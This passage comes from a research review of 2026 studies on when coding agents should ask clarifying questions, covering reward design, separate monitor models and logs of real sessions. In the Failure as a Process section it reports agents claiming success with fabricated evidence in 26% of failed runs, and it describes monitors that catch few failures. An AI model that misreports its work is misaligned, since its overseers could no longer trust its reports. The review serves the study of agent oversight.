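A fixed price has another problem, which is that someone has to choose it. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, set a cap on the average number of questions and let training find the price. The agent maximises the average share of tests its code passes, subject to

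average questions per task ≤ d

Their method, PPO-Lagrangian, adds a price called a Lagrange multiplier (λ, lambda) to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each batch of 32 attempts, the program updates the price:

new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (average questions in the batch − d)

If the cap is 0.75 and a batch averages 1.25 questions per problem, λ, the penalty weight on questions, rises by 0.05. If the average drops below the cap, λ falls, but never below zero. Because the cap applies to the average, the agent can ask two questions about a hard problem and none about an easy one. Several questions in one message count separately, so the agent can't lower its count by bundling them.

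Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, was trained on 303 short Python problems with descriptions that were ambiguous, contradictory or cut short, and tested on 417 others. Where the table shows two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Cap | Questions per task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3%, 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78, 0.72 | 76.1%, 74.8% |
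| 1.0 | 0.86, 1.07 | 77.8%, 76.4% |

With a cap of 0.75 questions per task, the model asked fewer questions than before training and passed more tests in both runs. Caps above 1.0 brought no further gain. Very low caps made the model worse, and it exceeded them in the final test, where nothing enforced the limit. For example, the model trained with a cap of 0.25 asked 0.42 questions per task in that test.

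At each turn, these agents either ask a question or submit their code, and submitting ends the task. They can't open a file, run a program or write a draft before asking. All their questions therefore come before any work, so the study doesn't test whether a cap improves mid-task asking. Rajput and Vogelstein also capped the average number of turns at four, the closest they came to penalizing delay. No batch averaged more than 3.33 turns, so this second cap had no effect.

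The method also trains the decision to ask only indirectly. Each output starts with a marker for asking or answering, and the algorithm updates the model using only the text after this marker. The choice between asking and answering still changes, because the same weights produce the marker and the text.

Part of the improvement comes from better code. With a cap of 1.0, training raised the score on tasks where the model asked nothing from 73.7% to 81.1%, and on tasks where it asked one question from 67.8% to 77.4%. The comparison is rough because these groups don't contain the same tasks before and after training, but much of the gain clearly doesn't depend on asking questions. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model scored zero because it submitted a bare formula instead of a function. Rajput and Vogelstein acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better questions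 from that of better coding.

Training did improve some questions. The only instruction in one problem was that the function should return "the sum of squared", with the rest missing. The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list. The trained model asked what the task was, learned that it should round each number up before squaring it, and passed every test.

### Judging one moment at a time

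Two other groups trained a second model that watches the agent and decides at every step whether to speak. Their rewards compare speaking at that step with staying silent, so they come closer to measuring good timing.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent changes shop orders or flight bookings. After each of the agent's tool calls, a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters could put a question to the simulated user. Its reward is the amount by which the answer moves the model towards the user's true goal:

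reward = average log-probability of the goal's tokens after the answer − the same average before the question

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. If the goal's tokens have a typical probability of 0.50 before the question and 0.60 after the answer, the reward is ln(0.60/0.50), or 0.18. If the agent doesn't ask, the probability stays the same and the reward is zero. A pointless exchange can distract the model and make the reward negative. The simulated user gave information only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise asking "tell me more" would have earned a large reward.

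With Qwen3-8B as the agent, training the questioner cut questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The agent completed 17.8% of tasks with the trained questioner, 14.9% with the untrained one, and 15.4% with no questions. Across five agents, average success was 27.3% with the trained questioner and 23.6% without one, and tasks took only 0.3 more steps.

Deng and colleagues also removed the "before" term, so that the model was rewarded only for its confidence after the answer. Success fell to 12.8%. When a language model rated the quality of each question instead, success was 13.2%. Both rates are lower than when the model never asks. The reward seems to work because it gives no credit for what the model could already work out without the answer.

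The reduction in wasted questions is more convincing than the gains in success, which are small. The airline test also had only 50 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent that gained most, improved by 6.4 points with the trained questioner and 6.3 with a larger, untrained one, but the trained questioner asked 0.7 questions per task, compared with 2.7 for the untrained one.

This reward depends on when the agent asks, because the information in the model's context changes as the task goes on. If a tool has just returned the customer's address, asking for it earns almost nothing. But the reward doesn't account for work already done, and it can be larger for a late question. Suppose the model gives fiscal quarters a 50% chance at action 2. By action 30 the context is full of calendar quarters, and the chance has dropped to 20%. An answer that raises it to 95% earns 0.64 at action 2 and 1.56 at action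 30, because by then the agent has gone further wrong.

During training, the algorithm compares questions only with others asked at the same point in the same task. This removes the bonus for waiting, but it also means the model can't learn that it should have asked 28 actions earlier.

The same limit applies to *Pulse* (Zhuang, Liang and Ren, 2026), which trains a model with 8 billion parameters to watch another agent carry out long personal tasks, such as booking a hotel. The model has records of the user's preferences and projects. At each step it can stay silent, give the agent extra information, or block the agent's next action. For example, it can stop a booking if the user needs wake-up calls and the agent hasn't checked that the hotel offers them.

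Pulse interrupts the agent, not the person, so its interruptions aren't check-ins, but the trade-off is similar because a needless interruption stops work that was going well. In training, a correct choice earns 1, a wrong interruption loses 1, and any other mistake earns 0. Zhuang and colleagues also trained a version with no penalty for wrong interruptions. The table's counts of wrong interruptions are calculated from the paper's totals and success rates, and the last two columns give task scores on two benchmarks.

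| Version | Interruptions | Correct | Wrong interruptions | π-Bench | MCP-Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 494 | 75.1% | 123 | 66.5% | 41.1% |
| No penalty | 557 | 68.4% | 176 | 69.2% | 43.8% |
| Penalty of −1 | 346 | 81.2% | 65 | 71.9% | 46.4% |

Training without a penalty for wrong interruptions made the model interrupt more often and less accurately. Adding the penalty reversed this because the model then needs to be more confident before interrupting. Suppose the model must either interrupt or stay silent, and interrupting is right with probability p. Without the penalty, the average reward is p for interrupting and 1 − p for staying silent, so the model should interrupt whenever p is above 50%. The penalty lowers the average reward for interrupting to p − (1 − p), so the model should interrupt only when p is above 67%.

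The more careful model also made fewer correct interruptions than the version without a penalty (281 compared with 381), but its task scores were higher. Perhaps some of the extra interruptions weren't necessary, or the more careful model avoided them by giving the agent the information earlier.

The required confidence here is 67%, compared with about 15% in the HiL-Bench example. Neither figure is based on measurements of how much interruptions bother people. A developer who trains an agent to ask sets a threshold like this, possibly without noticing.

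Pulse's reward depends on exactly when the model interrupts. A warning about wake-up calls is correct just before the agent makes the booking and wrong while it is still comparing prices. But the model can block only a pending action, so each opportunity to interrupt is clearly marked. Approval requests also have this marker, but clarifying questions don't.

Zhuang and colleagues also compared giving the agent the user's records only at the start with adding them as they became relevant. The π-Bench score was 56.4% with the first method and 61.8% with the second, though the second also gave the agent more information in total. Information may therefore be more useful when it arrives close to the decision it affects, which is an argument against putting everything into the first message.

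### Counting what happens later

Whether to ask now depends partly on what the agent will need later. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to take this into account. The agents did simulated household tasks, such as finding an object that someone might have moved to another room. They could make a limited number of requests for help, which came from a stronger model or a search over possible actions rather than from a person.

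The researchers first tried the obvious rule of asking for help when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. This worked for deciding when to give up on a task, but badly for deciding which steps needed help. The help pushed the chance of success above the threshold, the weaker agent took over again, and the chance soon dropped below it again. In one example, the agent kept switching back and forth and failed, while an agent that asked for help at random steps finished the task.

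Min and colleagues then gave 1 for success and charged r for each request. The agent should ask at a given step if

gain in the chance of success / extra requests it expects to make in total > r

Suppose r is 0.1, and help now would raise the chance of success from 50% to 70%. If this adds one request in total, the gain per request is 0.20, which is above r, so the agent should ask. If the help leaves the agent in a state it can't handle alone, and it needs two more requests afterwards, the gain per request falls to 0.07 and it should carry on without asking. The immediate benefit is the same in both cases, so a reward based only on the current step would be the same too.

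To apply the rule, the researchers recorded runs in which help arrived at random steps. They used these runs to estimate the agent's chance of success from each situation and what usually happened next, both with and without help. A program worked out the best choice for every situation, and the researchers adjusted r until the expected number of requests fitted the limit. They then trained a helper model to copy those choices. The calculation takes minutes, and they could repeat it for a new limit without collecting new runs.

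With one request per task, the trained helper did about as well as a system that got help at every step, or about eight times per task. The test sets were small, with 40 tasks for each of two task types. The agents slipped back because a stronger model's help lasts for only one step. The answer "fiscal quarters" stays useful for the rest of the task, so the switching problem may be much milder for clarifying questions.

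Of all these methods, this one is the closest to learning when to ask, and it could probably work for questions too. Forced-injection experiments already produce roughly the data the method needs. But a coding agent is hardly ever in exactly the same situation twice, so a program would have to estimate what comes next across far more situations than arise in a few rooms.

A simpler way to make an agent account for later consequences is to penalize each action during training. If a late answer forces the agent to redo 20 actions, it incurs 20 more penalties, which discourages late questions without any special rule about them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production training run that used this kind of penalty. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and it trained its own coding model on full software tasks in copies of the product's environment.

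Cursor mainly rewarded code that was correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. It added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When the model developed a bad habit during training, such as writing long trains of thought into code comments, the team sometimes added another reward to correct it. The report lists no reward for asking questions or for asking them at a good time.

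It does describe a penalty for length, which covers the model's tokens, tool calls and turns:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is the total effort, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty grows with effort, but at a decreasing rate. Cursor wants the model to handle easy requests quickly and spend longer on hard ones.

Redone work adds to x, so the penalty discourages rework. But this effect is weakest on long tasks, where a late question can waste the most work. With illustrative values of k = 0.1 and q = 2, going from 10 to 20 units of effort adds 1.67 to the penalty, while going from 100 to 110 adds 0.08. A question also adds a turn, so if nobody in the training environment can give a useful answer, the model learns from the penalty not to ask.

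Cursor separately tests how the model handles ambiguous prompts, and how it handles interruptions and feedback during a task. These behaviours are close to check-ins, though Cursor mentions no reward for check-ins themselves. None of these training runs combines full software tasks, a user who answers questions, and an explicit penalty for delay or rework.

### Better timing or better questions

The argument that agents can learn when to ask end to end starts with how simple the reward could be. Suppose the reporting agent earns 1 for a correct report and loses 0.01 per action. If it asks at action 2 and finishes at action 32, it earns 0.68. If it asks at action 30, redoes 20 actions and finishes at action 52, it earns 0.48. The training algorithm can compare the two attempts and favour the first, so nobody has to label the right moment to ask. If the gap that prompts the question only becomes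 visible at action 12, the same reward favours asking soon after that.

A long task doesn't rule this out either. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote during a run, even when the run was so long that the model had to summarise its progress several times. A question near the start can therefore get credit for work it saved much later. In the smaller studies, models were trained to make related decisions, and learned to stay silent more often, to avoid asking for clarification of precise requests and to avoid questions that burden the user.

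A sceptic could argue that all these improvements are in which questions to ask, or whether to ask at all, and not when to ask. Trinh and colleagues don't report at which step their model asked before or after training, so their results would look the same if it had learned to ask better questions just as late. Rajput and Vogelstein's agents couldn't ask late, and Deng and colleagues count questions without comparing early ones with late ones.

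A reward for passing tests may also do little to teach an agent when to ask. In the forced-injection experiment on SWE-Bench Pro, agents often passed even when they learned the goal near the end of a run. If the reward doesn't penalize effort, an agent trained on such tasks would get nearly as much reward for asking late as for asking early.

The algorithm also needs attempts in which the agent asks at different times. Sun and colleagues compared eight attempts at each task. If the agent asks roughly halfway through all eight, the comparison can't show whether asking earlier would have been better. This could plausibly happen, since most first questions in the free-running sessions came at a similar stage of the work. A developer could avoid this by prompting the agent to ask early in some attempts and late in others.

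The sceptical case fits the published results better, but it is a criticism of the rewards and doesn't show that better ones would fail. Better rewards may need careful design, because a penalty for delay alone would push the agent to ask about everything at action 2, before it has opened the folder that contains the finance manual. The reward would also need a penalty for needless questions, and the balance between the two penalties would determine how long the agent looks before it asks.

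If simulated users always reply before the agent's next action, the agent has no reason to learn to ask early and clean the transaction data while it waits, or to hold a minor question until the person is free. A better formula won't fix this. Training could teach those habits only if the simulated users sometimes took an hour to reply.

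## Leaving the decision to a separate monitor

Training an agent to time its questions requires access to its weights, which a company that builds on a commercial model usually doesn't have. The company can instead have a second model or a separate checking step read what the agent has done so far and decide whether it should stop. A second model may also have a fresher view, since it hasn't just spent 20 actions building a table on calendar quarters, but it starts from the same incomplete request.

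### One agent codes, another looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the work between two agents. The Main Agent explores the repository and edits the code, while the Intent Agent reads the record of the work and looks for missing information. They tested this scaffold on a version of SWE-bench Verified with important details removed from the 500 issues. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the revised version of the study, gives these shares of tasks resolved.

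| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Details missing, nobody to ask | 54.8% | not given |
| Details missing, one agent codes and asks | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Details missing, two agents | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete instructions | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent version's resolve rate was within a point of the rate with complete instructions. It asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, averaging 3.06 questions on each. On the 156 tasks where it didn't ask, it resolved 76.9%, compared with 77.6% for the agent that had nobody to ask. The overall rates imply that asking raised the resolve rate on the other 344 tasks from about 44% to 66%, so it mostly asked when asking helped. However, all 500 tasks had something missing, so this doesn't show whether the Intent Agent would avoid asking questions when a request is complete.

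Kimi K2.6 reached the same 69.4% but asked questions on 87% of the tasks. It averaged 8.71 questions per task, so a person would have had to answer more than three times as many. Even with a second agent, how readily the system interrupts someone still depends on the model.

The two versions also asked at different times. With Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent version asked 41.8% of its questions early in a run and 43.4% in the middle. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late. A simpler interactive baseline asked 97.6% of its questions early. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* treats the late questions as a sign that the single agent recognised its uncertainty too late.

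That's plausible, but the second agent changes more than the timing. It may ask better questions, and it gives the system another chance to catch mistakes. The single agent also beat the agent with nobody to ask by 6.4 points, so its late questions probably helped somewhat. The most useful comparison would be with the baseline that asked nearly everything early, but the article gives no resolve rate for it.

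Still, the two-agent version asked more than half of its questions after the early stage and did almost as well as an agent with complete instructions. This is some evidence that an agent doesn't have to settle everything before it starts, at least when repairing existing software. Asking first worked much better in *SWE-Clar*, where agents built whole applications.

*CONTRA* found that Ask or Assume often missed necessary questions on another benchmark, ClarifyCodeBench. With a limit of five questions, CONTRA's own method had a higher F1 with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also scored higher on a measure that gives less credit for important questions the later they are asked. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, but it suggests that the near-perfect recovery on SWE-bench may not carry over to other tasks.

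### How long a monitor has to act

A monitor has to step in before the agent has done too much damage. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Xiangxin Zhao, Han Li and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The runs came from seven models in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each run and decided the final labels.

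Each run has three marked points: the decisive error, which led to the failure; lock-in, after which the agent never got back on track; and the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7 and were locked in by around step 12, but the median first visible sign came only around step 16.

The median gap between error and lock-in within a single run was one step, although these figures seem to leave a monitor five steps to act. The difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference. In 39% of runs, the error left no room for recovery, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. A monitor that checks every five steps would therefore be fast enough for some failures but too slow for many others.

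In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent started building a website in the wrong folder. The researchers put lock-in at step 6. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when an attempt to commit the files showed that the agent wasn't in a repository.

Xiangxin Zhao and colleagues use "lock-in" for runs in which they saw no recovery, but they don't claim that recovery was impossible. If someone had told the agent at step 15 that it was in the wrong folder, it could probably have moved the files. The timings show how rarely these agents recovered on their own, but not how late a person's answer could still have helped. The models are also fairly old, with pass rates of 19% to 45%, so newer ones may fail at different points.

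Most of the failures didn't require a person's help either. In 57.9% of runs, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw that the program `sudo` wasn't installed, concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and created it somewhere else. It needed to be told to check, and asking the user would have wasted their time.

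A monitor also shouldn't stop the agent at every mistake, because 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Those recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery took 12. A long repair may therefore be a better reason to interrupt than a single error. The agent's final report is unreliable, since the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs.

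The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor on 600 runs, half of which had failed. It judged from the beginning of each run, without seeing the outcome, whether the run was already locked in. It was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it found only 18.2% of the locked-in cases. Its recall rose to 28.8% when the researchers also gave it the task's main requirements. For errors where the agent had ignored a stated requirement, recall rose from 3% to 22%.

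The monitor flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in. This figure understates what a monitor could do, because the researchers asked whether the run was *already* locked in and counted early alarms as wrong. A monitor asked to predict trouble might have done better. The effect of giving the monitor the requirements seems more important for check-ins. If a monitor misses most violations of a requirement it hasn't read, it will have the same trouble with a hidden requirement such as "use fiscal quarters".

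### Judging an action before it runs

A different group, Jiangrui Zhao, Chenglong Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, moved the check to the moment just before each action. Their monitor, HiSentinel, is a small language model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. It reads the task, the work so far and the next action the agent proposes, and then picks one of three responses:

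- Allow: the action runs unchanged.
- Redirect: the action doesn't run, and the agent gets a short correction and proposes another.
- Pause: the agent waits while a person supplies information, permission or a preference.

For the quarterly report, a monitor that detected the ambiguity could step in as soon as the agent proposed grouping the sales by calendar quarter.

To train HiSentinel, the researchers built SWE-Intervene, a set of 6,923 decision points from recorded coding sessions. GPT-5.5 read what happened after each point, then labelled it by whether stepping in would make the agent more likely to finish the task, rather than whether the action was flawed. Human reviewers then rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions, often because the agent was already fixing the problem or the pause came before anyone needed the information.

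The deployed monitor can't see the future, but a second model, the teacher, can during training. The teacher is a 30-billion-parameter model that reads the recorded outcome and judges whether the agent needed an intervention. The student, which becomes HiSentinel, sees only what was available before the action. It learns from the labels and from the teacher's probabilities:

loss = error on the three labels + λ × m × distance from the teacher

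Here λ (lambda) sets the teacher's influence. The switch m is 1 only if the teacher is right and seeing the outcome made it more confident in the right answer. Otherwise m is 0 and the student learns from the label alone.

Suppose an agent proposes an edit that later turns out to break the program. The teacher gives intervention a probability of 0.6 without the outcome and 0.9 with it, so m is 1. If the student gives 0.3 to redirecting and 0.1 to pausing, its total for intervening is 0.4, and training pushes this total towards 0.9. The label then specifies that the intervention should be a redirection. After enough examples, the student may recognise signs of failure before such an edit runs.

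Pauses were harder to teach because they are rare in ordinary records of coding agents. Many of these agents probably worked alone, and agents tend not to ask much even when they can. The researchers therefore took extra examples from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions, where an agent had called a tool named AskUserQuestion. They kept only questions the agent needed answered to make progress at that point. They removed each question and its answer, and trained the student to call for a pause based on the preceding context.

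This gives the monitor real examples of timing, but only from gaps an agent had already noticed. HiSentinel may therefore learn when agents usually ask, which is less useful than learning when they should have asked.

The teacher couldn't help with these examples either. Everything recorded after the question already reflects the user's answer, so Jiangrui Zhao and colleagues left these examples out of the teacher's training. The student learned them from the labels alone, so the method's main idea, learning from hindsight, applies mostly to redirection.

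### High scores at home, weaker ones elsewhere

On test examples from SWE-Intervene, the larger HiSentinel had an average F1 of 81.8% across the three responses. Its F1 was 92.9% for pauses and 66.3% for redirections. Prompting the same small model without training it gave an average of about 29%.

The score for pauses may overstate how well the monitor judges what is missing. Most inputs end with an action the agent proposes, but in the SWE-chat examples that action was the question, which the researchers removed. It isn't clear what replaced it. If these inputs look different from the rest, the monitor could recognise them by their form alone.

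The monitor did much worse on RootSE, an outside set of failed coding runs in which it had to find the earliest decisive error. It picked the exact step in 9.8% of runs and came within one step in 15.7%. The best rival method using the same small model found the exact step in 3.9%. The task doesn't quite match HiSentinel's training, which taught it to let recoverable errors pass. Even so, its accuracy is probably too low for a monitor meant to stop an agent at the right action.

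The researchers also ran HiSentinel alongside agents on two sets of tasks. The first, SWE-bench Verified Mini, has 50 tasks with their normal instructions. The second has 100 of the incomplete tasks from *Ask or Assume?*, with a simulated user to answer questions. The table shows the share of tasks the agents resolved alone and with the larger HiSentinel.

| Working agent | Normal instructions: alone | With HiSentinel | Details missing: alone | With HiSentinel |
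|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

The largest gains are 14 and 10 percentage points. The 14-point gain is only seven tasks out of 50. With the monitor, the agent solved eight tasks it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. An eight-to-one split would be fairly unlikely by chance, but the result is fragile. When the researchers stored and reused some of the monitor's calculations to save time, the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. Reusing calculations shouldn't change the monitor's decisions, and it changed only 13 in a check on 896 identical inputs. Sonnet 4.6 gained three tasks on each set, which could easily be noise.

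Training a monitor does seem to work better than only prompting one. Qwen3-Coder scored 30% on the normal tasks without a monitor, 18% with an untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model as its monitor, and 36% with the trained version of that model.

### Pausing or redirecting

Jiangrui Zhao and colleagues counted 242 interventions on the 50 normal tasks and judged 109 helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. They didn't separate pauses from redirections in these counts or report how much of the gain came from pauses.

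The results suggest that most of the gains came from redirecting the agent. The gains were largest on the normal tasks, where the agent has its full instructions and a person usually has little to add. In the researchers' main example, an agent working on the documentation tool Sphinx proposed an edit that wouldn't have stopped an unwanted warning. HiSentinel blocked the edit, and the agent read the code again and wrote a working version without anyone having to answer a question.

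With all three agents, the gains were smaller when details were missing. If pauses had added much, we would expect larger gains on those tasks, because the monitor could get missing facts as well as correct mistakes. This isn't conclusive, since the two sets contain different tasks. Rerunning the incomplete tasks with pauses switched off would directly show how much pauses add.

The distinction between redirecting and pausing also affects how cautious the monitor should be. When the researchers removed the teacher, the monitor raised fewer false alarms but missed more necessary interventions, and the resolve rate on the normal tasks fell from 44% to 34%. They suggest that an agent can often recover from a false alarm, whereas a missed error goes uncorrected. That is a reason to redirect freely, but each false pause interrupts a person, so HiSentinel would ideally need much more confidence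 to pause than to redirect.

### Marking the step where a pause belongs

Unlike these tests, *Morae* (Yi-Hao Peng, Dingzeyu Li and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the agent asked the user at the right moment, though for web tasks rather than coding. Morae is a browser agent for blind and low-vision people. If a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water and several flavours have the same price, Morae should stop and let the user choose.

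The researchers began with a week-long field study in which four people gave an earlier agent 576 requests that it could in principle carry out. In 182 cases (32%), the agent claimed to have finished although the request was ambiguous or incomplete. This is one of the few estimates of how often everyday requests need a clarifying question, but it comes from only four users and may not apply to coding. Follow-up interviews covered some of these cases, and in 95% of those the participants hadn't realised they had a choice, so they couldn't have corrected the agent afterwards.

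Morae doesn't use a separate monitor model. The same model, GPT-4o, checks its own work at every step by asking itself questions such as whether several products fit the request. It then follows four rules:

1. If an essential action remains, such as sorting the products by price, do that first.
2. If something is ambiguous and the agent has enough detail for the user to choose, pause.
3. If something is ambiguous but the details are missing, collect them.
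4. If nothing is ambiguous, carry on.

The third rule deliberately delays the question. Asking "which flavour?" before looking at the shelf would leave the user to guess what is available.

The test used 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. Annotators had marked the step where the pause belonged, and only a pause at that step counted as correct. An early pause counted as a false alarm and a late one as a miss. The comparison included Operator, OpenAI's browser agent.

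| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to pause when unsure | 60.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Questions set at the first step | 30.2% | 40.8% | 34.8% |
| New questions at every step | 32.6% | 57.9% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI Operator | 58.7% | 59.1% | 59.0% |
| Morae (every step, with planning) | 59.7% | 69.8% | 64.4% |

Checking at every step found more of the right moments to pause, but without planning, the agent often paused too early. Telling it to finish the essential actions first nearly doubled its precision, which supports exploring before asking.

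Morae paused better but did worse on tasks that needed no pause, succeeding on 44.8% of them compared with 55.5% for Operator. Its overall lead was only about two points. The exact-step rule is also strict, because it counts a pause one step late the same as never asking, though that delay is usually harmless when the agent is filling a shopping basket. Tasks averaged 5.4 steps, which makes finding the right step much easier than it would be in a coding session of 100 steps.

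### What a monitor can and can't see

A monitor takes less compute to train than a long-running agent. HiSentinel learned from 5,680 recorded decisions, so its developers didn't need to run a large coding model through thousands of new tasks with a simulated user. Ask or Assume works as a scaffold around existing models.

Running a monitor costs more, because it has to reread the work before every action. HiSentinel processed about 382,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified Mini. With the monitor, Sonnet 4.6's reported token use rose from 0.26 to 0.41 million per task on the normal set, and from 0.47 to 0.82 million when details were missing. These totals may not include everything the monitor read, because Qwen3-Coder's reported total with the monitor was 0.43 million tokens, which would leave implausibly few for the agent itself. A small model's tokens are much cheaper than a large one's,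 but an agent trained to ask doesn't need a separate monitor.

A monitor is also easier to reuse with different agents. The same HiSentinel worked with three, including Sonnet 4.6, whose weights outsiders can't train. A reward-trained agent's skill is only in its own weights, so a developer who switches models has to train again. Reusing a monitor for new kinds of work is harder, and the RootSE result gives little reason to expect that HiSentinel would stop an agent writing a quarterly report at the right time.

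A monitor may help most when an agent notices a problem but doesn't act on it. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. A monitor that reads this reasoning could raise the problem as a question. It can't do the same for an assumption that neither model has recognised, unless it has information the agent lacks, such as the company's accounting calendar.

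A separate monitor may see less than the agent does. HiSentinel reads at most 16,384 tokens at a time, and in one test the researchers had to cut the beginning of the input in 906 of 1,869 calls. If the user mentioned fiscal quarters early in a long session, the monitor could miss that message and pause to ask for something the agent already knows.

The working agent also has more information about what it could do next. HiSentinel can allow, block or suspend an action, but it can't send a question and let the agent keep working while it waits for an answer. An agent trained on whole tasks could in principle learn to do this. A scaffold could give a monitor the same option, but the monitor would then have to identify which work depends on the answer, and HiSentinel's training data has no labels for that.

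## What records of real coding sessions show

HiSentinel learned when to pause, partly from real sessions in which a coding agent stopped to ask its user a question. Such records also show how often agents ask and how often users step in without being asked. The users and projects are real, but nobody knows what was missing from the users' requests.

### Three ways to stop

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion that shows the user a question with a few answers to choose from. The reply comes back within the same turn, which runs from the user's message to the end of the agent's response. The tool mainly suits clarifying questions, though an agent can also use it to confirm a planned step.

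Claude Code, like OpenAI's Codex, has a plan mode. When the plan is ready, the agent calls a tool named ExitPlanMode to request approval for the whole plan. The user can then redirect the agent before it changes any code, for example by adding a requirement.

Permission prompts are approval requests for single actions. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, while Codex's approval policy covers only certain steps, such as using the network. The scaffold controls when these prompts appear, so they are not evidence of the model's judgment. A user may approve 40 file edits in an hour without answering any questions about what she wants.

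### Few questions, many corrections

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 public code repositories. The users had installed a tool from Entire.io that saves each session alongside the code they commit. The September 2026 release contains more than 229,000 user messages and about 2 million agent actions. Agents called AskUserQuestion 8,601 times, or 0.4% of all actions.

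The researchers calculated how often each side stopped or corrected the work in Claude Code, which accounts for 69% of the sessions.

| What happened | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped to ask for clarification | about 3% |
| The user interrupted the agent | 4.5% |
| The user pushed back after the agent's response | 45.7% |

The share of turns with a question was almost the same whether the agent or the person wrote most of the code. All three rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

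Users stepped in on half of all turns, about 16 times as often as the agent asked a question. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance. That may be true, but the ratio is weak evidence for it. The "pushback" it counts includes reports that the code doesn't work, and asking the user a question rarely prevents a bug. It also includes users changing their minds.

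In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for changes to a README file, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, so the request was probably clear enough. In another, the agent had overlooked a data field that was already available. In a third, the user threw out the agent's committed work and asked for a completely different approach. Only this last correction looks like one that a question might have prevented. These examples are illustrations, not a random sample, so they can't show how common each case is.

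The pushback figure is also approximate because a small language model labelled the messages. Its labels for whether a message was pushback matched human labels in 79 of 100 test cases.

Users' changes of mind, which Brehme and colleagues want benchmarks to include, seem to explain only a small part of it. Changing their mind was the user's main pattern in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others.

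Agents asked a question in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, restructured or connected to another system, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. This makes sense because a wrong guess usually does more damage in code than in an explanation.

### Anthropic's count points the other way

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. The study covers 500,000 sessions, sorted by how complex the user's goal was. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly.

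Baumann and colleagues note with surprise that agents ask questions much less often in SWE-chat than in Anthropic's data. Interruption rates are roughly similar, at 4.5% of turns in SWE-chat and about 5% to 9% in Anthropic's data, depending on the user's experience. The studies therefore differ mainly on questions, most likely because the researchers counted them differently.

SWE-chat's count appears to cover only questions that the agent asks through the AskUserQuestion tool. If the agent instead ends its response with "Did you mean fiscal quarters?", the log shows an ordinary finished turn. The user's reply, "Yes, fiscal", might then count as pushback, because the definition of a correction includes supplying missing context. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and judge why it had stopped, which can pick up questions asked in plain text. The users also differ, since Anthropic studied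 Claude Code users in general, while SWE-chat covers developers who chose to publish their sessions.

Claude asks more often on complex tasks, which Anthropic sees as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the result. The increase may also simply reflect the number of steps, since complex tasks tend to take more of them and an agent equally likely to ask at every step would still ask more often.

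Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping helps separate the two kinds of check-in. The percentages come from a sample of 500,000 completed turns, and the last column classifies each reason using this report's terms.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Kind of check-in |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Mostly clarifying questions |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Neither |
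| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Clarifying question |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | Neither |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | Approval request |

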